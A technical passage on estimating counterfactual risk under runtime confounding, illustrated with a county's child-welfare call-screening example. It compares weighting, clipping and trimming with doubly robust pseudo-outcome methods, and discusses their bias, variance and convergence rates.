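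Some of this noise is avoidable. When $V$ has a single value, pseudo-outcome regression gives what survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides the weighted total of the outcomes by $n$. The weighted fit gives the Hájek estimator, which divides the same total by the sum of the weights. That sum equals $n$ on average but not in every sample. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) notes that the Hájek estimator is identical to a coefficient from weighted least squares.

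*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an extreme example in which ten units all have outcome 1. Nine are selected with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.00001. If four of the nine are selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.8. If the rare unit is selected too, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases, because a weighted average of outcomes always lies within their range.

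*Collaborative Heterogeneous Causal Inference Beyond Meta-analysis* (2024) shows that, in large samples, the error of the normalised average behaves like an average of $(Y-\nu)$ times the weights. Because the weights multiply deviations from the mean rather than whole outcomes, the variance per family in the example falls from 1.465 to 0.825.

Normalising can increase the variance. If grave calls never led to a new referral, the variance would be 0.115 for the pseudo-outcome and 0.131 for the normalised version. In Khan and Ugander's analysis, normalising does better when outcomes tend to be high where propensities are low, which is the usual pattern when agencies intervene in the worst-looking cases.

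Weighting by an estimated propensity can be more precise than weighting by the true one, because the estimate corrects for chance imbalances in who was selected. If the county uses the observed share of screen-outs among mild and among grave calls, both weighted averages equal the plug-in estimate from the previous section, with a variance of 0.74 per family. This exact match requires a confounder with few values, so we can infer little from it about a propensity model with hundreds of inputs.

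Flexible second-stage models can easily overfit the remaining noise. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, tried the treatment-effect version of pseudo-outcome regression with neural networks. On a benchmark with 747 cases, its error was about three times that of subtracting one outcome regression from another. They attribute this to the variance of the pseudo-outcomes and think the method would need smaller networks and much stronger regularisation.

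### Bias from a wrong propensity

Treat $\hat\pi$ as a fixed function, estimated from other cases. The bias of the pseudo-outcome is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[\hat\xi \mid V=v] - \nu(v) &= E\left[\frac{\pi(V,Z)}{\hat\pi(V,Z)}\,\mu(V,Z) \,\Big|\, V=v\right] - E[\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v] \\
&= E\left[\left(\frac{\pi(V,Z)}{\hat\pi(V,Z)} - 1\right)\mu(V,Z) \,\Big|\, V=v\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the model estimates the propensity for grave calls as 0.25 instead of 0.2. Each screened-out grave call then counts as 4 families instead of 5, the bias is $0.5 \times (0.2/0.25 - 1) \times 0.6 = -0.06$, and the estimate is 0.34. An equal error in the other direction, to 0.15, produces a larger bias and an estimate of 0.50. For mild calls, a propensity estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.8 shifts the answer by only 0.006. Accuracy matters most where the propensity is small, which is also where the fewest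 cases received the decision.

The bias is first-order, so it shrinks only in proportion to the error in $\hat\pi$. If $\hat\pi \geq \epsilon$ and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the squared bias is at most $E[(\hat\pi-\pi)^2 \mid V=v]/\epsilon^2$. The plug-in's bias depends on the error in $\hat\mu$ in the same way. Weighting therefore replaces one hard regression with another, which helps only if the decisions are easier to model than the outcomes.

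The same mistake biases the weighted fit less. With $\hat\pi(1) = 0.25$, the weights sum to 900, and the estimate is $340/900 = 0.378$. If the allegation were unrelated to the outcome, the weighted fit would be unbiased here, while the pseudo-outcome average would still be 10% too low. Pseudo-outcomes with the wrong propensity also give probabilities that sum to 0.90 instead of 1. The estimated chance of a new referral is 0.34 and, with the outcome coded the other way round, the estimated chance of none is 0.56.

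### Extreme propensities

Suppose screeners had screened out grave calls only 2% of the time. About 10 of the 500 grave calls would be screened out, and each would count as 50 families. The pseudo-outcome variance would rise to 14.97 and the normalised variance to 7.1. One more new referral among those 10 families would raise the pseudo-outcome estimate by 0.05.

A common measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 320 for the 500 screened-out families in the original example and 39 for the 410 screened-out families in this one. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, warn that standard methods of inference tend to fail without warning when the effective sample size is small, partly because the weighted estimate may not be close to normally distributed.

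Estimating a small propensity also tends to bias its weight upward. Because $1/p$ is convex, an unbiased estimate of $p$ gives a weight that is too large on average. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) puts the relative bias at about $(1-p)/(Mp)$ when $p$ is estimated from $M$ draws. If $p = 0.02$ and it is estimated from 500 separate grave calls, the weight would be about 10% too high on average.

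**Clipping**, or truncation, replaces any estimated propensity below a cut-off $c$ with $c$. With $c = 0.1$, the screened-out grave calls count as 10 families each instead of 50. The pseudo-outcome variance drops from 14.97 to 0.70, but the estimate now centres on 0.16, which is lower than the risk for either mild or grave calls. The weighted fit instead centres on 0.27, which is the right answer for a population with 500 mild calls and 100 grave ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, describe the general rule that a case with propensity $\pi$ below the cut-off counts as only $\pi/c$ of a case.

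Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the sample size. For the pseudo-outcome average, clipping at 0.1 gives a lower expected squared error with fewer than about 250 families and a higher one with more. A cut-off that suits a pilot study may therefore suit a county's full records poorly. Choosing the cut-off by the width of the resulting confidence interval is also risky. When Ma and colleagues did so in a simulation with a doubly robust estimator, the estimates moved further from the true value as overlap got worse.

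Clipping small propensities has no effect when none fall below the lower cut-off. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), for example, uses a cut-off of 0.025, which caps the weights at 40, but all 1,566 estimated propensities in its data lie between 0.044 and 0.759. Analysts should report how many cases their cut-off affects, because a cut-off that affects none does not change what is being estimated.

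**Stabilised weights** replace $1/\pi(V,Z)$ with $g(V)/\pi(V,Z)$, where $g(V) = P(A=a \mid V)$. Boyer and colleagues used such weights to predict cardiovascular risk without statins. The weighted fit minimises $E[g(V)(Y^a-m(V))^2]$, which gives more weight to values of $V$ where decision $a$ was common. The target is still $\nu$ if the candidates include it, but otherwise the best fit shifts towards the kinds of cases that past decision-makers usually selected. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023) similarly notes that differently weighted losses for treatment effects can target different quantities.

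Stabilising removes only the variation in the weights that $V$ explains. Families with the same history have the same $g(V)$, so a grave call still counts 40 times as much as a mild one when the propensities are 0.02 and 0.8. Under runtime confounding, this remaining variation is often what causes the trouble. Stabilising also doesn't work for pseudo-outcomes, because multiplying them by $g(V) = 0.5$ in the original example would halve the answer to 0.2.

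**Restricting the population**, or trimming, drops the cases with low propensities. In the example it drops the grave calls and gives 0.2, the risk for families with mild allegations. The problem, which is specific to runtime confounding, is that the allegation is not among the tool's inputs, so the tool cannot identify the families the number applies to. Trimming still works if someone else can apply the restriction at the time of use. For example, a screener who knows that the law requires an investigation can ignore the score. Otherwise the restriction has to depend on $V$ alone, which in the example would exclude every family or none.

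*Estimating quantile treatments without strict overlap* (2025) finds that clipping gives a lower mean squared error than trimming, because it limits the influence of low-propensity cases without discarding them. But *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) argues that poor overlap is not in itself a reason to give up the original question. Ma and colleagues propose keeping that question and calculating how abruptly outcomes would have to change in the region of poor overlap to overturn the conclusion.

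None of these remedies can supply missing information. Liu and colleagues distinguish chance shortages of a decision, which more data can fix, from structural ones, which persist however much data is collected. If the county never screened out a grave call, the largest weight in the example would be only 1.25. The weighted fit would give 0.2 and the pseudo-outcome average 0.1, and neither would look unstable. One clue to the problem is that the weights would sum to only 500 for 1,000 families.

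### When weighting is a reasonable choice

Weighting works best when the decision probabilities are known. A lender might approve a random 5% of the applicants it would normally reject, or an algorithm might randomise and log the probability each time. Then $\hat\pi = \pi$ and the bias is zero, however complicated the outcomes are. Kennedy notes that pseudo-outcome regression with known propensities behaves like the oracle up to constants. These constants can be large, since the lender's weights would be 20. In Kennedy's simulation of a treatment effect with propensities of 0.1 and 0.9, doubly robust pseudo-outcomes, the subject of the next section, had nearly 20 times less variance than weighted ones.

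Weighting is also attractive when the decision follows a simple rule. Suppose screeners' choices depend smoothly on only two recorded variables, while the outcome depends on all twenty from the earlier example. With smoothness $\beta = 2$ and 10,000 cases, the squared error in the propensity is of order 0.002, compared with 0.22 for the outcome regression. The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ reduces this advantage, but it is only 25 when propensities are no lower than 0.2.

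Rare outcomes are another reason to prefer weights. Boyer and colleagues cite them, along with a well-understood decision process, when discussing how to estimate a model's error, and the same reasoning applies to fitting a model. If only 20 of the 500 screened-out families had come back, an outcome regression on dozens of confounders would have only 20 events to fit, while the propensity model would still have 500 screen-outs and 500 investigations. Weighting would make the confounding easier to adjust for, but the risk itself would still be hard to estimate because the final prediction would rest on those 20 events.

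## Doubly robust pseudo-outcomes

The plug-in method gives the wrong answer if the outcome regression is wrong, and weighting gives the wrong answer if the propensity is wrong. Doubly robust methods estimate both functions and use each one to limit the damage from errors in the other. They replace the missing $Y^a$ with

$$\hat\psi = \hat\mu(V,Z) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\hat\pi(V,Z)}\,\big(Y - \hat\mu(V,Z)\big).$$

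The first term is a prediction for every case. The second is a correction, which is zero unless the case received $a$. For cases that did, it is the observed outcome minus the prediction, multiplied by $1/\hat\pi$ so that each observed outcome also corrects the predictions for similar cases whose outcomes are missing. Dropping the correction gives the plug-in method, and setting $\hat\mu$ to zero gives the weighted pseudo-outcome from the previous section.

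Coston and colleagues use $\hat\psi$ in two stages:

1. Among the cases that received $a$, regress $Y$ on $V$ and $Z$ to get $\hat\mu$. Over all cases, regress $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ on $V$ and $Z$ to get $\hat\pi$.
2. Compute $\hat\psi$ for every case and regress it on $V$. The result is $\hat\nu_{\mathrm{DR}}(v)$.

Statisticians have long averaged this pseudo-outcome over a whole sample to estimate the overall mean of $Y^a$. If its average estimates the overall mean, regressing it on $V$ should estimate the mean given $V$. Kennedy uses this reasoning for treatment effects, calls the resulting method the DR-Learner, and traces the general idea to a 2006 paper by Mark van der Laan.

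With the true $\mu$ and $\pi$, the pseudo-outcomes in the running example are as follows.

| Allegation | What happened | Families | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Screened out, new referral | 80 | 1.2 |
| Mild | Screened out, no new referral | 320 | −0.05 |
| Mild | Investigated | 100 | 0.2 |
| Grave | Screened out, new referral | 60 | 2.6 |
| Grave | Screened out, no new referral | 40 | −2.4 |
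| Grave | Investigated | 400 | 0.6 |

The average over the 1,000 families is 0.4, as it should be, although several of the individual values make no sense as probabilities.

### The bias is a product of two errors

Treat $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ as fixed functions, estimated from other cases, and leave out their arguments. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[\hat\psi \mid V=v] - \nu(v)
&= E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\hat\pi}(Y-\hat\mu) + \hat\mu - \mu \,\Big|\, V=v\right] && \text{(since } \nu(v) = E[\mu \mid V=v]) \\
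&= E\left[\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}(\mu-\hat\mu) - (\mu - \hat\mu) \,\Big|\, V=v\right] && \text{(averaging over } A \text{ and } Y \text{ given } V, Z) \\
&= E\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}-1\right)(\mu-\hat\mu) \,\Big|\, V=v\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first factor is zero if the propensity is right, and the second is zero if the outcome regression is right. The mistakes in the two preceding sections, both for grave calls, were $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$ instead of 0.6 and $\hat\pi(1) = 0.25$ instead of 0.2. Making both at once gives a bias of $0.5 \times (0.2/0.25 - 1) \times (0.6 - 0.5) = -0.01$.

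| Mistake | Plug-in | Weighted pseudo-outcomes | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $\hat\pi(1) = 0.25$ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The two errors also have to occur in the same kinds of cases to bias the estimate. If the propensity were wrong only for mild calls and the outcome regression only for grave ones, the doubly robust estimate would still be exactly 0.40, even though neither function was correct for all calls.

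The correction reduces variance as well. With the true functions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\psi \mid V=v) = E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y^a \mid V,Z)}{\pi(V,Z)} \,\Big|\, V=v\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v\big),$$

which is $0.5 \times 0.16/0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.2 + 0.04 = 0.74$ in the example. The weighted pseudo-outcome had a variance of 1.465, and $Y^a$ itself has 0.24. Knowing $\mu$ precisely matters little here. With the true propensity and some other function $\hat\mu$, the variance grows by $E[(\mu-\hat\mu)^2(1-\pi)/\pi \mid V=v]$. For $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$ that adds only 0.02. For $\hat\mu = 0$ it adds 0.725, which takes the variance back up to 1.465.

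If the first stage takes the return rate in each allegation group, the residuals sum to zero within each group, so the correction vanishes and the doubly robust estimate equals the plug-in estimate. The method is useful when $Z$ is too rich for group averages and the first stage has to smooth.

### Two meanings of "doubly robust"

People use "doubly robust" for two different guarantees. The older one concerns models that may be wrong however much data there is. Suppose a county fits a logistic regression for $\mu$ and another for $\pi$. If either has the right form, the estimate converges to $\nu$, even if nobody knows which one is right. The guarantee is modest because both forms could easily be wrong. Even when one is right, the bias shrinks only as fast as the error in that function, so the rate is no better than for the plug-in or for weighting.

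The newer guarantee, sometimes called rate double robustness, concerns flexible methods that get closer to the truth as data accumulate but are never exactly right. The doubly robust bias depends on the product of the two errors. If more data halved both errors in the example, giving $\hat\mu(1) = 0.55$ and $\hat\pi(1) = 0.225$, the plug-in bias would fall from 0.05 to 0.025 and the doubly robust bias from 0.01 to 0.0028.

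Coston and colleagues distinguish this property from a weaker one, in which the errors are squared but each function must still be learned quickly. Suppose the typical error in $\hat\pi$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and the error in $\hat\mu$ like $n^{-1/10}$. Their product shrinks like $n^{-0.6}$, but a bound that contains the square of each error shrinks only like $n^{-0.2}$, because the error in $\hat\mu$ dominates. Kennedy makes this comparison with earlier general results by Dylan Foster and Vasilis Syrgkanis, whose bounds involve the errors of all the nuisance functions separately.

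The same pattern holds with more nuisance functions. Outcomes can be missing, for example, when families move away and the county never learns whether anyone reported them again. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) adds a model for the chance that an outcome is missing. Its error bound contains one term for the second-stage regression and six products of nuisance errors. The outcome regression can converge slowly as long as the propensity and missingness models converge quickly.

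### Kennedy's oracle inequality

The bias formula describes the average of $\hat\psi$ at each $v$, but the final prediction comes from a regression on noisy values of $\hat\psi$, and this regression must not magnify the first-stage errors. Kennedy proves a general result on this for regressions on estimated outcomes, which applies whether the predictors are $V$ or the full set of covariates.

Let $\hat E_n\{\,\cdot \mid V=v\}$ be the second-stage method's prediction at $v$ when it is fitted to a given set of outcomes. Let $\hat b(v)$ be the bias derived above, and let $R_n(v)$ be the root expected squared error of $\hat E_n\{\psi \mid V=v\}$, the same regression run on pseudo-outcomes computed from the true $\mu$ and $\pi$. The result has three premises.

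The nuisance estimates and the second-stage regression must use independent samples, for reasons that the next section explains.

The second-stage method must be stable, meaning that

$$\frac{\hat E_n\{\hat\psi \mid V=v\} - \hat E_n\{\psi \mid V=v\} - \hat E_n\{\hat b(V) \mid V=v\}}{R_n(v)} \to 0$$

in probability whenever $\hat\psi$ approaches $\psi$. In words, swapping the true pseudo-outcomes for estimated ones may change the fit by the bias, but whatever else it changes must be negligible compared with the error that the regression would have anyway.

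Finally, $\hat\psi$ must converge to $\psi$, though it can do so at any rate. Both nuisance estimates therefore have to be consistent, so the theorem supports the newer meaning of double robustness and does not cover a model that stays wrong however large the sample.

The conclusion is that

$$\hat\nu_{\mathrm{DR}}(v) = \hat E_n\{\psi \mid V=v\} + \hat E_n\{\hat b(V) \mid V=v\} + \text{a remainder smaller than } R_n(v).$$

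If the middle term is also smaller than $R_n(v)$, the method is oracle efficient, meaning that in large samples its predictions behave as they would if the true $\mu$ and $\pi$ were known.

The current version of Kennedy's paper defines stability this way and proves that all linear smoothers satisfy the definition. A linear smoother predicts with a weighted sum of the outcomes whose weights depend only on the predictors. Besides the methods named in the plug-in section, linear smoothers include series methods, local polynomials, nearest-neighbour matching and kernel ridge regression.

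The lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, is not a linear smoother, because the outcomes determine which predictors it keeps. Boosted trees are not linear smoothers either, for a similar reason. Kennedy suspects that the result holds more widely but leaves the proof to later work. This gap matters in practice because Coston and colleagues used the lasso as the second stage in their application to child-welfare data, where they wanted a final model that people could read.

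### The bound under runtime confounding

Theorem 3.1 of Coston and colleagues gives a more concrete bound on the expected squared error of $\hat\nu_{\mathrm{DR}}(v)$:

$$M_{\mathrm{DR}}(v) \lesssim M_{\text{oracle}}(v) + M_\pi(v)\, M_\mu(v)$$

Here $M_{\text{oracle}}(v)$ is the expected squared error of the oracle that uses the true $Y^a$ of every case, and $M_\pi(v)$ and $M_\mu(v)$ are the mean squared errors of $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\mu$ among cases with predictors $v$. The plug-in bound had the same first term, but its second term was the error of $\hat\mu$ alone.

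The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. This bounds the bias by the product of an error for $\hat\pi$ and an error for $\hat\mu$. Squaring the bound and averaging over possible training samples gives the product in the theorem. The averaging step requires $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\mu$ to come from separate samples, so the theorem needs three samples in total.

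The sign $\lesssim$ hides two constants that can be large. One comes from dividing by $\hat\pi$. In the example with both mistakes, the mean squared errors of $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\mu$ are 0.00125 and 0.005, and their product is about 0.000006. The squared bias is 0.0001, which is 16 times the product, because the estimated propensity for grave calls is 0.25 and $1/0.25^2 = 16$. With estimated propensities near 0.02, the factor would be 2,500. The theorem assumes that the true propensity stays away from zero, but the argument also requires the estimated propensity to stay away from zero, which a flexible classifier doesn't guarantee.

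The other constant comes from the choice of oracle. Kennedy compares with a regression on $\psi$, which has a variance of 0.74 in the example, whereas the oracle in Theorem 3.1 uses $Y^a$, which has a variance of 0.24. Coston and colleagues' stability conditions treat the two errors as being of the same order, so an estimator can be "oracle efficient" in their sense and still need three times as many families as the oracle.

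### What the product does to convergence rates

Suppose a county records eight confounders, two of them predictors in $V$ and six in $Z$. Suppose also that $\nu$, $\mu$ and $\pi$ all have smoothness 2. An estimate of a function of $p$ inputs then has squared error of order $n^{-4/(4+p)}$.

- The oracle learns a function of two variables, so its error is of order $n^{-4/6} = n^{-2/3}$.
- The plug-in has to learn $\mu$, a function of eight variables, so its error is of order $n^{-4/12} = n^{-1/3}$.
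- The doubly robust method has to learn both $\mu$ and $\pi$ at the rate $n^{-1/3}$, but only their product counts, and $n^{-1/3} \times n^{-1/3} = n^{-2/3}$.

The doubly robust method thus matches the oracle's rate. Halving its error takes about 2.8 times as much data, while halving the plug-in's takes eight times as much. At 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, the error bound is 0.002 for the doubly robust method and 0.046 for the plug-in, which would need 100 million cases to reach 0.002.

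These numbers put the county exactly on the boundary. If $\mu$ and $\pi$ both have smoothness $s$, and $d$ counts the variables in $V$ and $Z$ together, the product is no larger than the oracle term when

$$s \geq \frac{d/2}{1 + d_V/\beta_\nu},$$

where $d_V$ is the number of predictors and $\beta_\nu$ the smoothness of $\nu$. (Coston and colleagues print the smoothness of $\mu$ in the denominator, but their preceding inequality gives that of $\nu$.) In the example the right-hand side is $4/(1+1) = 2$. A single overall average is more demanding. As Kennedy notes, the corresponding condition for estimating an average effect at the root-$n$ rate is $s \geq d/2$, or 4 here. A function is harder to learn than an average, so the oracle is slower and the nuisance estimates do not have to be as good to keep up with it.

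The table compares this county with the larger one from earlier sections, which had four predictors and sixteen further confounders. The last row shows the hypothetical case where screeners in the larger county act on only two recorded variables. All values are for 10,000 cases, with constants ignored.

| Setting | Oracle term | Added by plug-in | Added by doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 predictors, 8 confounders in all | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
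| 4 predictors, 20 confounders in all | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| The same, with a simple propensity | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |

In the middle row, the doubly robust bound is much smaller than the plug-in's but still larger than the 0.024 for treatment-conditional regression, whose bias does not go away with more data. On these figures, the doubly robust method would have the smaller bound only after roughly 300,000 cases. If the decisions follow a simple rule, this problem disappears, because the propensity can be learned quickly enough to make up for the slowly learned outcome regression.

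Such bounds depend heavily on the assumed rates. In the sparse example from the plug-in section, $\nu$ depends on 25 of 400 predictors and $\mu$ on 45 of 500 variables, and here we assume $\pi$ depends on the same 45. Coston and colleagues assume a squared error of order $k^2\sqrt{\log d/n}$ for a model with $k$ relevant variables. With that rate, the product drops below the oracle term at about 280 million cases. Kennedy uses the faster rate $k\log d/n$, which requires stronger assumptions about the data and gives about 500 cases for the same method and data. The theory explains why a product helps, but an agency can't use it to work out how many records it needs.

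### When $V$ already contains every confounder

If $Z$ is empty, treatment-conditional regression is already valid, and adding a second stage does not improve the rate. With eight predictors and no further confounders, the oracle, treatment-conditional regression and the doubly robust method all have errors of order $n^{-1/3}$. Coston and colleagues therefore expect the plug-in and doubly robust methods to perform similarly when $V$ contains nearly all the variables.

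Treatment effects differ in this respect. The effect of an investigation may be zero for every family even if the risks with and without one vary widely between families, so a second stage can help even when all the confounders are available. A prediction under one decision involves no difference between risks that could be simpler than the risks themselves, so its second stage helps only by averaging over $Z$.

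The exception, as in the section on weighting, is when an agency insists on a final model simpler than the true $\nu$. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta, 2023) identifies this situation and runtime confounding as the two in which direct regression is inadequate.

Vansteelandt and Morzywołek show that small errors in the propensity have no first-order effect on the weighted fit from the previous section if the candidate models include the truth and $V$ contains every confounder. The weights only determine how much each case counts in the regression, and the right function fits every case. This robustness is lost if any confounder is missing from $V$.

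### When both nuisance estimates are poor

A product of two errors is small only if the errors are small. Keep $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$, but suppose the propensity for grave calls comes out as 0.05 instead of 0.2. Each residual among the screened-out grave calls now counts 20 times instead of five. The bias is $0.5 \times (4-1) \times 0.1 = 0.15$ and the estimate is 0.55. The plug-in, which ignores the propensity, still gives 0.35. The correction had the right sign but was four times too large. (Weighted pseudo-outcomes would average 1.30, which is not even a probability.)

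The bias formula shows when this happens. If the outcome regression is wrong for one kind of case, the correction multiplies the plug-in's bias by $1 - \pi/\hat\pi$. This reduces the size of the bias if $\hat\pi$ is more than half the true propensity $\pi$ and increases it if $\hat\pi$ is less than half. Overestimating the propensity is safer, since the bias then never exceeds the plug-in's. This is an argument for clipping small estimated propensities. Clipping does much less harm here than it did with pure weighting, because it leaves a bias only to the extent that $\hat\mu$ is also wrong in the clipped region.

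Analysts can partly check the two nuisance models on held-out cases. They observe $A$ for everybody, so they can test $\hat\pi$ on all of these cases. They can test $\hat\mu$ only on cases that received $a$, which are scarce where a small propensity makes the correction volatile.

### Can another method beat the product?

Several recent papers show that, in closely related problems, there is no better way to combine two poor nuisance estimates without further assumptions.

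Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, suppose that an analyst has nuisance estimates from a black box, such as a neural network, and knows only how large their errors might be. They ask how well any method could then do in the worst case. They study, among other quantities, the average covariance between the decision and the outcome among cases with the same covariates. The standard estimator multiplies the residuals from the two regressions, and its bias is the average product of the nuisance errors. They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Roughly, the propensity and the outcome regression can each contain fluctuations too fine to detect with the available sample. If the fluctuations coincide, they change the average covariance by about the product of their sizes, and the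 analyst can't tell from the data whether this has happened.

Later work extends the result to models in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone. For a yes-or-no treatment, *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) proves that the usual method, double machine learning, is optimal up to constants even if the analyst knows the distribution of the covariates. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) finds that, for given limits on the black box's approximation error and random error, knowing which class of functions it draws on doesn't improve the worst-case rate either. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) works out the best attainable error from the sample size and those two kinds of error. In practice, the nuisance models with the lowest individual prediction errors therefore aren't necessarily the best pair for estimating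 the target.

If the analyst knows how smooth $\mu$ and $\pi$ are, higher-order estimators can correct part of the remaining product. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (Bonvini and colleagues, 2024) combines black-box error rates with some smoothness assumptions. Its estimator for average treatment effects can converge much faster than the standard doubly robust one under certain conditions.

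Even then there is a floor. *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation* (2026) considers treatment effects given all $d$ covariates. If the effect has smoothness $\gamma$, no method can reach the oracle rate when the average smoothness of the two nuisance functions is below

$$\frac{d/4}{1+d/(2\gamma)}.$$

With eight covariates and $\gamma = 2$, this limit is 0.67. If both nuisance functions are equally smooth, Kennedy's condition for the DR-Learner requires a smoothness of at least 0.8. More elaborate methods can therefore help reach the oracle rate only when the smoothness is between 0.67 and 0.8.

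These theorems concern either a single number or a treatment effect given every covariate. In the running example, $\nu$ is a single average, so it closely matches the first case. For a function $\nu(v)$ that averages over a large $Z$, the theorems suggest, but do not prove, that the product is hard to improve on.

### Pseudo-outcomes outside the range of the outcome

With both mistakes from the example, a screened-out grave call has a pseudo-outcome of $0.5 + 0.5/0.25 = 2.5$ if a new referral followed and $0.5 - 0.5/0.25 = -1.5$ if none did. This is not a quirk of the chosen numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome, a case that received $a$ has

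$$\hat\psi = 1 + (1-\hat\mu)\left(\frac{1}{\hat\pi}-1\right) \text{ if } Y=1, \qquad \hat\psi = -\hat\mu\left(\frac{1}{\hat\pi}-1\right) \text{ if } Y=0.$$

Since $\hat\pi$ is at most 1, the first value is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so every observed outcome ends up at or beyond the edge of the range.

The average pseudo-outcome over many cases is usually between 0 and 1, but the average over a few cases may not be. In a hypothetical group of ten families with a particular history, five have mild calls and five have grave ones. Screeners screen out four of the mild calls and two of the grave ones, and none of these six families comes back. Even with the true $\mu$ and $\pi$, the average pseudo-outcome for the ten families is $-0.30$. When Vansteelandt and Morzywołek simulated a yes-or-no outcome, between 2% and 7% of the doubly robust predictions were outside the range from 0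 to 1.

They met a more serious version of this problem in hospital data. They predicted the seven-day mortality of 3,728 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, both if dialysis or a similar treatment began within 24 hours and if it did not. Most patients did not get early treatment, and some had extreme propensities. The pseudo-outcomes under early treatment varied so much that the doubly robust predictions were poor. The methods agreed much better on mortality without early treatment, which was the more common decision.

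The easiest remedy is to clip the final predictions to the range from 0 to 1. This can't increase their error, because the true $\nu$ also lies in that range, but it doesn't change erratic predictions inside the range. Clipping the pseudo-outcomes before the second stage is a mistake, because their extreme values contain the correction. By the formulas above, clipping turns each observed case's value back into $Y$ and leaves the other cases at $\hat\mu$. The result is the plug-in variant that keeps real outcomes and fills in the rest, which gives 0.36 when $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$, whatever the propensity.

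### Alternatives to regressing the pseudo-outcome

One might instead choose the prediction function $m$ that minimises a doubly robust estimate of its own squared error, without computing pseudo-outcomes at all. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek start from this idea. For each case, the relevant part of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\hat\pi}\Big[(Y-m)^2 - (\hat\mu-m)^2\Big] + (\hat\mu-m)^2.$$

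Expanding the squares gives $m^2 - 2\hat\psi m$ plus terms without $m$, which is the same as $(\hat\psi - m)^2$ up to a constant. Minimising the doubly robust risk under squared error is therefore equivalent to regressing the pseudo-outcome. Getting different predictions requires changing either the outcome regression or the loss.

**Changing the outcome regression.** Vansteelandt and Morzywołek's proposal, the i-learner, relies on splitting the pseudo-outcome into two parts:

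$$\hat\psi = \underbrace{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,Y + \mathbf{1}\{A\neq a\}\,\hat\mu}_{\text{imputed outcome}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,\frac{1-\hat\pi}{\hat\pi}\,(Y-\hat\mu)}_{\text{extra correction}}$$

The imputed outcome stays within the range, and only the extra correction can push the pseudo-outcome outside it. The i-learner adjusts $\hat\mu$ until the extra correction no longer affects the fit, and then drops the correction. It does this by refitting the outcome regression among the cases that received $a$, starting from $\hat\mu$ and adding terms of the form $b_j(V)(1-\hat\pi)/\hat\pi$, where the $b_j$ are simple functions of $V$ such as cosines. A lasso penalty limits the number of terms. Finally, the i-learner fits an ordinary regression of the imputed outcomes on $V$.

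In the example with both mistakes, all families have the same $V$, so only one term is added. A logistic refit raises the estimated risk after a grave call from 0.5 to 0.598, and after a mild one from 0.2 to 0.205. The final prediction is 0.3998, compared with 0.39 from the pseudo-outcomes. The example favors the method, because the added term is largest for grave calls, where $\hat\mu$ was wrong. The general theory assumes that $\nu$ is fairly smooth and depends on only some of the predictors. The choice of final regression still matters, because a linear regression on imputed outcomes can give predictions outside the outcome's range, while a method that averages outcomes, such as a random forest, can't.

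Van der Laan, Carone and Luedtke (2024), in *Combining T-learning and DR-learning*, develop a similar approach, EP-learning, for treatment effects and risk ratios. They too adjust the outcome regression first, so that the plug-in estimate of a model's risk needs no further correction and, in large samples, performs like the fully corrected version. They were also motivated by a computational problem with risk ratios, where the doubly robust loss can give some cases negative weights. Negative weights can make the loss non-convex, and much standard software for forests and boosted trees accepts only non-negative weights.

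**Changing the loss.** Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta keep the pseudo-outcome but replace squared error with the loss used in logistic regression. The prediction is $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a weighted sum of functions of $V$, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The method minimises the average of

$$-\hat\psi \log \sigma(\theta) - (1-\hat\psi)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta)\big).$$

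They warn that this objective may not be convex in finite samples, which could make it hard to minimise. That worry seems unnecessary for the logistic form, their default, because the expression simplifies to $\log(1+e^\theta) - \hat\psi\theta$, which is convex in $\theta$ even if $\hat\psi$ is 2.5 or $-1.5$. However, it may have no minimum. For the ten families with an average of $-0.30$, the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ goes to minus infinity and the prediction approaches 0. Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta avoid this by restricting the coefficients to a bounded set, and a penalty on large coefficients would also work. Many logistic-regression programs reject outcomes outside the range 0 to 1, so an analyst may have to write the objective by hand.

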